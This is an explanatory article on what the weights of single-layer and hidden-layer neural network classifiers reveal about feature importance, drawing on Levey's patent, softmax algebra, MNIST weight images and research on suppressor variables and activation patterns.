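# What a Neural Network's Weights Show About Which Features Drive Each Class

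## The claim and the networks it concerns

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through many weighted sums. The multipliers in those sums are the network's weights. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights until the network's answers on a collection of examples are close to the right ones. Many networks are classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of categories. For example, a bank's network might sort loan applications into "approve" and "decline", and another might sort images of handwritten digits into ten groups.

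People who rely on a classifier often want to know which parts of the input decided its answer. Training stores what the classifier has learned in its weights, so the weights are the obvious place to look. According to a claim that goes back at least to the early 1990s, whether the weights can show this depends on the network's structure. In the simplest networks, each weight connects one input to one category, and its sign and size show whether the input counts for or against that category and how strongly. If there is an intermediate layer between the inputs and the categories, the weights no longer seem to be readable in this way.

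### Features, classes and scores

A *feature* is a number that goes into the network, such as an applicant's income, the brightness of one pixel, or the count of some word in a text. A *class* is a category the network can output. *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's (2025) textbook on language processing, gives an example that uses six features to decide whether a film review is positive. The sample review criticizes the writing and then praises the cast and the music. The weights are made up for illustration.

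| Feature | Value in this review | Weight | Value × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words from a list of positive words | 3 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Number of words from a list of negative words | 2 | −5.0 | −10.0 |
| Contains "no" (1 or 0) | 1 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Number of first- and second-person pronouns | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Contains "!" (1 or 0) | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Logarithm of the review's length | 4.19 | 0.7 | 2.93 |

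The products in the last column add up to 0.733. The classifier then adds a *bias*, a constant that does not depend on the input, here 0.1. The total, 0.833, is the *class score* for "positive", also called the logit. A score can be any number, so with two classes the sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, converts the score $z$ into a probability between 0 and 1. Here the probability is 0.70.

With more than two classes, each class has its own set of weights, its own bias and its own score. If $x_i$ is the value of feature $i$ and $w_{ci}$ is the weight from feature $i$ to class $c$, the score of class $c$ is

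$$s_c = b_c + \sum_i w_{ci}\,x_i .$$

The *softmax* function then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. It raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. *Neural Networks* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) gives an example in which the scores 0.6, 1.1, −1.5, 1.2, 3.2 and −1.1 become the probabilities 0.055, 0.090, 0.0067, 0.10, 0.74 and 0.010. The score of 3.2 is two points higher than the score of 1.2, and its probability is more than seven times as large.

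The textbook also states the present-day form of the claim about weights. Jurafsky and Martin write that a weight represents "how important that input feature is to the classification decision", and that it is positive if the feature is evidence for the class and negative if it is evidence against it. They conclude from the weights of 2.5 and −5.0 in the table that negative words are about twice as important as positive ones.

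### With and without a hidden layer

A small network can be drawn as two columns of dots. The three dots on the left are the features income, debt and years in the present job, and the two on the right are the classes "approve" and "decline". A line connects each feature to each class, and each of the six lines represents a weight, so anyone who asks about debt and "decline" can find the one weight that links them.

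Adding two hidden units between the three features and the two classes replaces the six direct connections. Six new connections join each feature to each hidden unit, and four join each hidden unit to each class. The network now has ten weights, none of which connects a feature directly to a class.

The middle dots are *hidden units*, and together they form a hidden layer. A hidden unit does much the same as the film-review classifier did: it takes a weighted sum of the features, adds a bias, and passes the total through an *activation function*, a fixed curve that bends the result. One common choice is the sigmoid again. Another is tanh, a similar S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The simplest, and perhaps the most widely used, is the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which leaves positive totals alone and replaces negative ones with 0. Jurafsky and Martin take a unit with weights 0.2,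 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5, and feed it the values 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. The total is 0.87. A sigmoid unit would pass on 0.70, a ReLU unit 0.87. The class scores are then weighted sums of whatever the hidden units pass on:

$$h_j = f\Big(a_j + \sum_i v_{ji}\,x_i\Big), \qquad s_c = b_c + \sum_j u_{cj}\,h_j .$$

Here $h_j$ is the value of hidden unit $j$, $f$ is the activation function, $a_j$ is the unit's bias, and $v$ and $u$ are the two layers of weights.

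Hidden units also differ from the other dots in that nobody specifies what they should compute, while whoever assembles the data knows what each feature measures and what each class stands for. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) describes how to train a network with such units. An output unit's error is the distance between its output and its target, the correct answer. A hidden unit has no target, so its error signal is passed back from the units it feeds, in proportion to the weights that connect them. Training therefore adjusts a hidden unit to reduce the errors of later units, and what it comes to compute may not match anything people have a word for.

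Sources name these networks differently. Rumelhart and colleagues count the inputs as a layer, so they call a network without hidden units "two-layer". Reed and Marks (1999), in *Single-Layer Networks*, count only the layers of active units and call the same network "single-layer". Jurafsky and Martin also leave out the inputs, so their "2-layer" network has a hidden layer. *Single-Layer NN Notes*, a set of online notes based on a well-known statistics textbook, uses "single-layer" for a network with one hidden layer. Either name can therefore mean a network with or without a hidden layer. From here on, a single-layer network is one whose only weights run directly from features to classes.

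### Levey's patent

Curt Levey made an early and unusually plain statement of the claim in a patent for the neural-network software company HNC, *Neural network having expert system functionality*. Levey was concerned that neural networks work largely as black boxes, while a lender who turns down an applicant has to give an explanation. Levey wrote that the problem is less serious for "two-layer" networks, "i.e., those without hidden layers", because in these networks the weight between an input and an output gives the magnitude and direction of their relationship.

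The applicant filed the first application on 27 July 1990 and later abandoned it. HNC filed the surviving version on 30 December 1991 as a continuation-in-part, which carries over an earlier application and may add to it, and the patent was granted on 14 March 1995. A European counterpart, *A neural network with expert system functionality* (1992), was published on 29 January 1992 and cites the same July 1990 priority date. The passage about weights was therefore written by the end of 1991. It may well date from 1990, but it could also have been added in the continuation-in-part.

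Levey noted that the property that makes a single-layer network simple to read also limits what it can represent. The relation between an input and an output is fixed and cannot change direction, so the network cannot represent a case where both too little and too much of something are bad, as with body temperature. It also cannot represent what Levey called interdependencies among inputs and statisticians call interactions, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another. The standard small example is exclusive-or, in which the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two switches is on. Turning on the first switch has to raise the score if the second is off and lower it if the second is on, and no single fixed weight can do both. Rumelhart and colleagues note that a network can solve this without a hidden unit if it is given a third input that is 1 only when both switches are on,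 but this requires a person to notice the interaction and build it into the features by hand.

How much accuracy a network loses by having no hidden layer depends on the task. *On the Effectiveness of Interpretable Feedforward Neural Network* (Li, Fung and Abusitta, 2022) restates the claim in nearly Levey's terms: softmax regression, a network with no hidden layer, shows how much each feature contributes to a result because it treats the features independently. On images of the ten handwritten digits, softmax regression classified 92.82% correctly and an ordinary network with hidden layers 98.46%. On artificial data in which the class depends on certain features being "on" together, the figures were 87.53% and 97.80%. When the task was only to distinguish the digit 0 from the digit 1, softmax regression lost no accuracy, with 99.95% against 99.93%.

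Levey confined the claim to networks without hidden layers, but a two-sentence wiki entry on the discussion site LessWrong puts no condition on the kind of network. According to the entry, which LessWrong user Travis Rivera last edited on 7 October 2017, neural nets already determine the key features that matter to a decision, and the importance of a feature "is represented by the weight on a particular neuron/input-feature". That phrase covers two different cases. The weights into a class are on input features in a single-layer network, but on neurons in a network with a hidden layer. In the second case, a large weight marks an important hidden unit without showing which features the unit responds to.

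### The argument in steps

Spelled out, the full argument has two halves, one for each kind of network.

1. In a single-layer network, each weight joins one feature to one class.
2. That weight is the feature's effect on the class score.
3. That effect is what it means to say that the feature "drives" the class. So the weights of a single-layer network show which features drive each class.
4. In a network with a hidden layer, no weight joins a feature to a class.
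5. The hidden units in between have no given meaning.
6. So the weights of such a network cannot be read at all.

Steps 1 and 4 only describe how the networks are wired, and the two pictures above show that they are correct. Step 2 follows from arithmetic, because raising one feature by one unit while holding the others fixed changes the score by exactly that feature's weight. Step 5 is true of the training data, which contain no labels for hidden units, but a unit may still acquire a meaning during training that someone could discover afterwards.

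Step 3 is a definition, and a good deal hangs on it, because "drives" has at least three senses in ordinary use:

- *Effect in the model*: how much a class score changes when someone changes one feature and holds the others fixed.
- *Statistical association*: how closely the feature and the class go together in the data, whatever any network computes.
- *Cause in the world*: whether altering the feature in real life would alter the thing being classified.

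One of these can be true without the others. Suppose a lender's network has a negative weight on the number of recent credit inquiries. An extra inquiry then lowers the approval score, which is an effect in the model. Applicants with many inquiries may also default more often, which is an association. Neither fact establishes that making fewer inquiries would make an applicant any better at repaying. Step 2 establishes only an effect in the model, so the first half of the argument is sound only if "drives" refers to that kind of effect throughout.

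Step 6 is the weakest. Steps 4 and 5 rule out taking a single weight as the answer, but they do not rule out calculating with several weights at once. Levey did not draw the strong conclusion either. The patent describes explanation in networks with hidden layers as "a difficult problem", and most of its text is an attempt to solve it.

Levey's example is a network that scores personal loans using thirteen features, three hidden units and one output. It has 13 × 3 + 3 = 42 weights, none of which connects a feature directly to the output. To find how much a feature contributed to the decision on a particular applicant, Levey replaces the applicant's value with a default, typically the average, and calculates how much the output changes. The calculation uses only six weights, the three from the feature to the hidden units and the three from the hidden units to the output. It adds the change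 in the feature times the connecting weight to each hidden unit's total, reapplies the activation function, and recomputes the output. The result applies only to that applicant, because the same change in a feature can change the output by a different amount when the other features have different values. Levey's patent also covers a way of turning the whole network into if-then rules, an early example of rule extraction.

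The patent also describes a second measure of contribution. Two of the sample applicant's thirteen values were missing, but the other eleven were enough to guarantee approval whatever the missing two turned out to be. Levey computes how much each known value adds to that guarantee by treating the value as unknown and seeing how far the lowest possible output falls. For this applicant, the length of the credit history did least to support approval under both measures, but the most important factors differed. Under the first measure, the number of new accounts contributed most, and credit inquiries fell below the cut-off for a significant contribution, which Levey had set at a fifth of the largest. Inquiries were one of the two most important factors under the second. Both rankings come from the same 42 weights and the same applicant, so the difference must come from how the two measures define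 a contribution.

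## What a weight says in a single-layer network

The case for reading a single-layer network's weights directly is a piece of algebra, and it needs no assumption about the data or about how training went. The softmax function divides $e^{s_A}$ and $e^{s_B}$ by the same sum to get the probabilities of classes A and B. Dividing one probability by the other cancels that sum:

$$\frac{p_A}{p_B} = e^{\,s_A - s_B}, \qquad \log\frac{p_A}{p_B} = s_A - s_B .$$

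The ratio $p_A/p_B$ is the *odds* of A against B, and its natural logarithm is the *log-odds*. In a softmax, the log-odds equals the difference between the two classes' scores, so a lead of two points in Jurafsky and Martin's example made one class about seven times as probable as another ($e^2 \approx 7.4$), whatever the remaining scores were.

Writing the two scores out as weighted sums gives

$$\log\frac{p_A}{p_B} = (b_A - b_B) + \sum_i (w_{Ai} - w_{Bi})\,x_i .$$

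The log-odds of class A over class B have a separate term for each feature. Raising feature $i$ by one unit changes only that feature's term, so the log-odds change by exactly $w_{Ai} - w_{Bi}$, whatever values the other features have.

### A loan example

Suppose a lender's network sorts applications into "approve", "refer" (to a human officer) and "refuse". It uses two features, and all its biases are zero.

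| Feature | Approve | Refer | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, in units of £10,000 | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Number of missed payments | −1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

For income, the gap between the "approve" and "refuse" weights is 0.8 − (−0.6) = 1.4. An extra £10,000 therefore multiplies the odds of approval against refusal by $e^{1.4}$, about 4.1. For missed payments the gap is −1.9, so each missed payment divides those odds by about 6.7.

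A weight describes a feature's fixed effect on scores and log-odds, but the feature's effect on a probability depends on the other features. For an applicant with two missed payments, increasing income from £30,000 to £40,000 raises the odds of approval against refusal from about 1.5 to about 6.0. With only one missed payment, the same increase raises the odds from about 10 to about 40. The odds rise by a factor of 4.1 in both cases, but the probability of approval rises from 0.47 to 0.75 with two missed payments and from 0.80 to 0.93 with one.

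With three or more classes, even the direction of that effect can vary. Income has a weight of −0.2 for "refer", which seems to mean that richer applicants are less likely to be referred. Take an applicant with three missed payments, though. At £10,000 the probability of referral is 0.12, at £20,000 it is 0.16 and at £30,000 it is 0.20, and by £50,000 it has fallen back to 0.13. The formula for the rate of change explains why:

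$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x_i} = p_c\Big(w_{ci} - \sum_k p_k\,w_{ki}\Big).$$

A class's probability rises with a feature when the class's weight for that feature is above the average across all classes, with each class counted in proportion to its current probability. At a low income this applicant will almost certainly be refused, so the average is close to refusal's −0.6, and the probability of the class with weight −0.2 rises with income. As approval becomes more likely, the average climbs past −0.2 and that probability starts to fall. Levey's observation that the relation between an input and an output cannot change direction therefore holds for scores and for the odds between any two classes, but not for the probability of a class whose weight lies between the others.

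### Itemising one decision

The film-review table broke a single score down by feature, and Li and colleagues call each feature's part of the score its contribution to the class. The table for the applicant with £30,000 and two missed payments has a column for each class and one for the difference between approval and refusal.

| | Approve | Refer | Refuse | Approve minus refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
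| Income (3 × weight) | 2.4 | −0.6 | −1.8 | 4.2 |
| Missed payments (2 × weight) | −2.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 | −3.8 |
| Total | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

The entries add up exactly to the scores. The last column shows that income moved the log-odds by 4.2 towards approval and the missed payments moved them by 3.8 towards refusal, so approval scored slightly higher. In a network with interactions, some of the score would depend on both features jointly, and the analyst would have to decide how to divide that part between them.

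Each feature's contribution depends on what counts as zero. An applicant with a clean record has a value of 0 for missed payments, so the clean record contributes nothing, although the applicant would surely count it in their favour. Measuring each feature from its average avoids this. If the average applicant has missed half a payment, a clean record contributes −1.9 × (0 − 0.5) = 0.95 towards approval. The contributions still add up exactly, but now to the difference between this applicant's score and an average applicant's. Levey's first measure of contribution uses the same baseline when it replaces a value with the average.

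### Only differences between classes have meaning

Adding 1.0 to all three income weights changes them to 1.8, 0.8 and 0.4. For an applicant with an income of £30,000, each of the three scores rises by 3. The differences between the scores stay the same, and so do the probabilities, for this applicant and every other. But the weight from income to "refuse" has changed from −0.6 to 0.4, so someone looking only at that weight would conclude that income counts against refusal before the change and in favour of it afterwards.

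The weights for every feature can be shifted in the same way. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2010), in *Regularization Paths for Generalized Linear Models via Coordinate Descent*, state that subtracting the same list of numbers from every class's weights leaves the probabilities unchanged. But the shift does change the first three columns of the bill. With the shifted weights, income contributes +1.2 to the refusal score instead of −1.8. The "approve minus refuse" column stays the same, so it is the one to show an applicant.

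To get one definite set of weights, the people who build a network need some further rule. University of Edinburgh course notes on softmax regression mention two. One is to set all the weights of one class to zero, so that each remaining weight is a comparison with that class. The other is to add a penalty on large weights to the quantity that training minimises, usually the sum of the squared weights times some constant. Programmers mostly add this penalty for a different reason, to stop a network from fitting accidents of its training data, but it settles the matter of the shift as well. Shifting a feature's weights by $t$ has no effect on how well the network fits the data, so the best $t$ is the one that makes the penalty smallest:

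$$\min_t \sum_c (w_{ci} - t)^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \sum_c (w_{ci} - t) = 0 .$$

The solution is to subtract the feature's mean weight across the classes from each of its weights, so that they sum to zero. The loan weights already do: 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.6 = 0, and −1.0 + 0.1 + 0.9 = 0. The squared income weights sum to 1.04, compared with 4.04 for the shifted version.

Friedman and colleagues prove that penalizing the absolute sizes of the weights centres them on their median instead of their mean. The rows below all describe the same effect of income on the same predictions.

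| Rule | Approve | Refer | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights sum to zero (squared penalty) | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Median weight is zero (absolute-value penalty) | 1.0 | 0 | −0.4 |
| "Refuse" is the reference class | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

The weight from income to "refer" is negative, zero or positive depending on the rule. (A real penalty would also shrink the gaps between the weights, which the table holds fixed.)

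Without any penalty, the sum of the classes' weights can depend on where training starts. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, includes an exercise to show that, with two classes, this sum never changes during gradient descent, the basic training method that repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. The same is true for any number of classes, because each class's weights change in proportion to its predicted probability minus the correct one, and those differences sum to zero across classes. A network that starts with all its weights at zero therefore ends with weights that sum to zero, while one that starts with random weights keeps its initial sum. Subtracting the mean across classes before reading the weights removes this leftover.

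The overall size of the weights can be just as arbitrary. If a set of weights classifies every training example correctly, doubling all the weights and biases keeps every decision the same and makes the network more confident, which lowers the training error further. According to the textbook, no finite set of weights is then best. Without a penalty on large weights, the factor of $e^{1.4}$ in the loan example might have become $e^{2.8}$ after longer training. Comparing weights within one network makes sense, but a larger weight in a second network may only mean that the second network trained for longer.

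### Units and standardising

Weights within a network are hard to compare because each one is an effect *per unit* of its feature. If the lender records income in pounds instead of tens of thousands of pounds, the weight of 0.8 becomes 0.00008. An income of £30,000 still contributes 2.4 to the approval score, because the recorded value is now 10,000 times larger. The network computes the same scores, but a list of features sorted by size of weight now puts missed payments far ahead of income.

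A common remedy is to standardise the features by subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of spread. The weights then describe the effect of a typical difference between applicants. Suppose the standard deviation is £15,000 for income and 0.5 for missed payments. Before standardising, missed payments have the larger effect on the log-odds of approval against refusal, at 1.9 per missed payment compared with 1.4 per £10,000 of income. After standardising, income has the larger effect, at 1.4 × 1.5 = 2.1 compared with 1.9 × 0.5 = 0.95 for missed payments.

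Standardised weights are the same whether money is measured in pounds or in units of £10,000, but they depend on how much each feature varies among the applicants. If a second lender used the same network on people whose missed payments had a standard deviation of 2, the standardised effect of missed payments would be 3.8, and they would rank first again. A yes-or-no feature that is "yes" for half of all applicants has a standard deviation of 0.5, while one that is "yes" for one in a hundred has a standard deviation of about 0.1. If switching either of them on changes the score by the same amount, the rarer one still gets a standardised weight only about a fifth as large. Standardising also doesn't help when features are correlated, and it doesn't show whether a feature causes anything.

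When training includes a penalty on large weights, rescaling an input changes the network's predictions as well as its weights. With income in pounds, a weight of 0.00008 adds almost nothing to the penalty, so nearly all of the penalty comes from the weight on missed payments. With income in millions of pounds, the same effect needs a weight of 80, which the penalty strongly reduces.

Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, measured how much the method of rescaling features can change a model's weights. They fitted linear models to four datasets, with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights. They compared two common rescaling methods, standardising the features and dividing each by its largest absolute value. They then converted the weights back to the original units, so any remaining difference came from the fitting.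 On one dataset, the five weights that were largest after standardising were all exactly zero under the other method. On a dataset of house prices, one weight was −1.4 under the first method and −0.78 under the second. These models predict a number instead of a class, but the penalty acts on a classifier's weights in the same way.

Larsson and Wallin found no obvious way to rescale yes-or-no features. The proportion of "yes" values in a feature affects its fitted weight. Scaling by the standard deviation cancels this effect when the penalty is on squared weights, and scaling by the variance cancels it when the penalty is on absolute weights, but both corrections make the estimated weights less stable. No scaling of the kind they studied cancels the effect for a mixture of the two penalties.

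### Weight images of digit classifiers

Pixels all have the same unit and a natural arrangement. MNIST, a standard collection of scanned handwritten digits, has images of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each with a value from 0 for black to 1 for white ink. A single-layer network for the ten digits has 784 weights for each class, which can be laid out as a 28 × 28 image. In the lecture slides *How Neural Networks See (Part 1)*, Guerzhoy and Zhang (2018) explain that, among inputs of the same overall magnitude, the input proportional to a class's weights gets the highest score for that class, so the score is higher the more the input looks like the weight image. Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging*, call this display natural for linear models and much less informative for deep networks.

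In the most favourable cases, a picture of the weights shows the classifier's whole rule. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, made two artificial classes of images in which the left half was random noise and the right half was entirely black or entirely white. They trained a linear support vector machine, which, like a single-layer network, scores an input by a weighted sum of its features. It separated the classes perfectly, with weights close to zero across the left half and equal across the right half.

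When Tanay and Griffin trained the same kind of classifier on real digits to tell 3s from 7s, its weights resembled the average 3 minus the average 7. Ink counts toward "3" where 3s usually have it and 7s don't, and against "3" where 7s usually have it and 3s don't. Because this classifier has a single set of weights for the two classes, the weights already show a difference between them and can't include an arbitrary shift.

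Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, had reached a more pessimistic conclusion on the same task. They displayed the sign of each weight and described the result as "not readily recognizable" as having to do with 3s and 7s. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, replied that showing only the signs had obscured the pattern, because it makes a near-zero weight look as strong as a large one. This produced a noisy border three to five pixels wide. When they used a squared penalty and displayed the actual weights, both a 3 and a 7 were visible. However, their classifier got 4% of test images wrong, against 1.6% for the one Goodfellow and colleagues had trained, so they gained some of the legibility by giving up accuracy.

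The penalty strongly affects how much of the digit is visible. Tanay and Griffin trained the 3-versus-7 classifier at seven penalty strengths and measured the angle between its weights and the plain difference of the averages, treating each list of 784 numbers as a direction in space. The angle was about 4 degrees at the strongest penalty and about 83 degrees at the weakest, where the weights looked like random noise. The test error was lowest at an intermediate penalty.

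Standardising, the usual remedy for mismatched units, made the weights harder to interpret in this case. Pixels near the border hardly ever contain ink, so their standard deviations are tiny, and dividing by them magnifies the rare values where ink does appear. After Tanay and Griffin standardised every pixel, the classifier misclassified only 1.2% of test images, but a few border pixels dominated its weights. Altering pixels outside the digit could change the classification. The weights correctly described an accurate classifier, but neither a 3 nor a 7 was recognisable in them.

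With ten classes, accuracy is also a poor guide to how the pictures of the weights will look. In *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models*, Baek, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained two single-layer networks on MNIST. One used ordinary softmax scores, and the other scored each class by the distance between the image and the class's weights. Both classified about 92.5% of test images correctly. The softmax network had non-zero weights scattered over the blank background. A pixel that is 0 in every training image contributes nothing to this network's scores, so without a penalty, training leaves that pixel's weights at their random starting values. The second network's weights looked like digits, with almost nothing at the edges.

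The second set of pictures is easier to recognise, but its weights show roughly what a typical member of each class looks like, not the effect of each pixel. Because the network works with distances, brightening a pixel moves the image closer to a class if the pixel is darker than the class's weight, and further away if the pixel is brighter. The effect of a pixel therefore depends on the image, whereas ordinary weights are readable because each gives a fixed effect per unit.

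Even when the weights form a legible picture, a single pixel's weight explains very little. It measures exactly how the score changes when that pixel alone gets brighter, but a person would hardly ever name one pixel as the reason an image is a 3. Goodfellow and colleagues changed every pixel by at most a quarter of the range from black to white, each in the direction that hurt the classifier most. This raised the 3-versus-7 classifier's error from 1.6% to 99%. If the weights have an average size of $m$, such a change can move the score by 0.25 × 784 × $m$, or 196$m$, whereas switching one typical pixel from black to white moves it by only $m$. Tanay and Griffin enlarged the digits to 200 × 200 pixels, about fifty times as many. Each pixel then had a far smaller share in the score, but the weight image looked much the same and the error stayed at 2.7%.

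## Whether a large weight shows that a feature matters in the world

In a single-layer network, a weight is a feature's exact effect on a class score when the other features stay fixed. A large weight on a medical measurement doesn't show that the measurement is related to the disease, or that changing it would help the patient. People often draw such conclusions from weights, but two features are enough to produce a counterexample.

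### Features that cancel noise

The best-known counterexample comes from *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013), which describes two channels that record a person's brain activity under two experimental conditions. Channel 1 picks up a signal $s$ that differs between the conditions, along with the person's heartbeat $d$, so its reading is $x_1 = s + d$. Channel 2 picks up only the heartbeat, so $x_2 = d$. Subtracting the second reading from the first leaves $s$, so the best classifier has weights of 1 and −1. The two weights are equally large, even though channel 2's reading does not depend on the condition. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue.

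Statisticians call a feature like $x_2$ a *suppressor variable*. It is unrelated to the class by itself but helps a classifier cancel noise in another feature.

A suppressor can even get the larger weight. In a second example, $x_1$ averages 1.5 in one class and −1.5 in the other, while $x_2$ averages 0 in both. Within each class, $x_1$ has a variance of 1.02, $x_2$ has a variance of 0.15, and their covariance is −0.30. When both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariances, the best weights are the inverse of the covariance matrix times the difference between the class averages:

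$$\begin{pmatrix} w_1 \\ w_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.02 & -0.30 \\ -0.30 & 0.15 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 7.1 \\ 14.3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The uninformative feature gets twice the weight of the informative one because of how the noise in $x_1$ varies with $x_2$. Dividing the covariance by the variance of $x_2$ gives −0.30/0.15 = −2, so when $x_2$ is one unit above its average, the noise in $x_1$ is on average two units below its own. Adding $2x_2$ to $x_1$ offsets this decrease.

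| Score used to classify | Correlation with the class | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ alone | 0.83 | 6.9% |
| $x_2$ alone | 0.04 | 50% |
| $x_1 + 2x_2$ | 0.92 | 1.0% |

Haufe and colleagues report these correlations for a sample of such data, and the 0.04 is sampling error around a true value of zero. The error rates follow from the distributions. Dropping $x_2$ would multiply the classifier's error rate by about seven, so training should give it a large weight.

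Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give the general formula for two features of this kind. If the noise in the two features has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, then

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}.$$

The ratio has no upper limit, because $s_2$ can be arbitrarily small. Part of the ratio's size comes from the features' units, and standardising the features removes that part. In the example above, standardising reduces the suppressor's weight from twice the other weight to 43% of it. But the suppressor's weight reaches zero only if the noise in the two features is uncorrelated.

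Correlated noise can also give an informative feature a weight of zero or reverse the sign of its weight. Suppose two features each have a variance of 1 within each class and a covariance of 0.8, and that the first is on average 1 higher in class A than in class B. If the second is on average 0.8 higher in class A, its best weight is zero, even though it would be useful on its own. If it is 0.5 higher, the best weights are in the ratio 2 to −1, so the second feature counts against class A although members of class A tend to have more of it.

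### Activation patterns

Haufe and colleagues propose turning the problem around. The weights are a recipe for computing a score from the features. To find out which features carry the signal, one needs the reverse, a description of how each feature varies with the score:

$$x = a\,s + \varepsilon .$$

Here $s$ is the classifier's score, $\varepsilon$ is whatever in the features does not correlate with the score, and the list $a$ is the *activation pattern*. Their theorem states that every linear classifier has exactly one such description. For a classifier with several scores, the patterns are the columns of $A = \Sigma_x W \Sigma_s^{-1}$, where $W$ holds the weights and $\Sigma_x$ and $\Sigma_s$ are the covariance matrices of the features and the scores. For a single score, this reduces to

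$$a_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_i, s)}{\mathrm{Var}(s)} .$$

In a two-class softmax network, $s$ would be the difference between the two class scores.

The score in the example is $x_1 + 2x_2$. Across both classes together, $x_1$ has a variance of 1.02 + 1.5² = 3.27, so its covariance with the score is 3.27 − 2 × 0.30 = 2.67. The variance of the score is also 2.67, so $a_1 = 1$. The covariance of $x_2$ with the score is −0.30 + 2 × 0.15 = 0, so $a_2 = 0$. The pattern is therefore 1 and 0, even though the weights are in the ratio 1 to 2.

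If the features are uncorrelated, $a_i$ is proportional to $w_i$ times the variance of feature $i$, so weights and patterns have the same signs and the same zeros. They are proportional for every choice of weights only if the features also have equal variances, a condition that Haufe and colleagues leave out. They add that uncorrelated channels hardly ever occur in brain recordings.

To compare the two kinds of map, they made artificial recordings with a known signal map, using 64 channels in an 8 × 8 grid. A signal that followed the class, with some random variation, appeared in the upper left and lower left corners with opposite signs. A distractor unrelated to the class appeared in the upper left and upper right. Each recording was 10% signal, 60% distractor and 30% other noise, and the layout of the noise changed across 100 datasets of 1,000 samples each. They trained logistic regression,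 which for two classes is equivalent to a single-layer network, and correlated each map with the true map of the signal.

| Map | Correlation with the true map |
|---|---|
| Weights, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Weights, absolute-value penalty | 0.65 |
| Weights, squared penalty | 0.76 |
| Correlation of each channel with the class | 0.87 |
| Covariance of each channel with the class | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Activation patterns | 0.96 to 0.99 |

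All the weight maps had large values in the upper right corner, where only the distractor was active. These values varied so little between datasets that they would have passed a significance test. A penalty on large weights brought the weights closer to the truth but did not remove the problem. A researcher may add a penalty that makes the weights sparse in the belief that only a few brain areas are involved, but sparse weights can extract a signal that is present in many channels.

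Haufe and colleagues found a similar contrast in real recordings. They used a related linear method to extract five brain rhythms from scalp recordings of a person resting in a parked car. Each activation pattern closely fit a single electrical source inside the head, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98. The corresponding weights fit much less well, with correlations of only 0.27 to 0.56 even for the best-fitting source.

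In the simulation, the plain covariance between each channel and the class, which involves no classifier, did as well as the activation patterns. Patterns describe the data and depend on the classifier only through its scores. If those scores are inaccurate, leftover noise also shows up in the pattern, so Haufe and colleagues advise checking a classifier's accuracy before interpreting its pattern. Someone who wants to know how the network would respond to an edited input still needs the weights.

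### How serious the problem is

Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, object that the 2013 examples are special cases with weak signals. They took five minutes of resting activity from 38 usable electrodes inside the skull of one epilepsy patient. They cut the recording into short segments, labelled each one A or B at random, and added an artificial signal to the A segments on electrodes they chose. They varied the signal's strength from 1 to 8 times the noise and its spread from 2 electrodes to all 38. They trained two kinds of linear classifier and checked whether electrodes without any added signal got large weights.

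Such electrodes rarely appeared among the ten with the largest weights, especially when the signal was strong and widespread. The false positives disappeared at high signal strengths. Testing each electrode separately, which many researchers treat as the ground truth, also produced false positives when the signal was more than four times the noise. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda conclude that researchers can sometimes trust weights as a stand-in for the real signal.

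The reassurance is smallest when the signal is weak and confined to a few electrodes, which is common. By the same paper's estimates, signal strengths in real recordings of this type range from −4 to 10, and typically only 2% to 20% of electrodes respond selectively to a given condition. The experiment also used noise from only one patient, and the added signal had no particular relation to the layout of that noise. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda say it is hard to tell which situation applies to a given problem.

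One could also reply that the weights in these examples are correct. In the second example, raising $x_2$ by one unit while holding $x_1$ fixed does raise the log-odds by 14.3. The suppressor has a large effect in the model, and the mistake is to treat that effect as an association with the class. This is a good defence of the weights, but it makes "the classifier uses this feature" less clear than it sounds. In the heartbeat example, a stronger heartbeat raises both readings equally, so the score $x_1 - x_2$ does not change. The score depends on $x_2$ only when someone edits that one number in the input.

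Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that most people who ask for an explanation need to know more than a feature's effect in the model. Their minimum requirement, the *statistical association property*, is that every feature to which a method gives non-zero importance is statistically associated with the thing being predicted. Weights do not meet this requirement, and neither do many popular methods for explaining more complex models, several of which return the weights when applied to a linear model. In their medical example, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a classifier may use a patient's age to work out what reading would be normal. Age then gets a substantial weight, and a doctor who knows that age is irrelevant to the disease may wrongly reject a good classifier.

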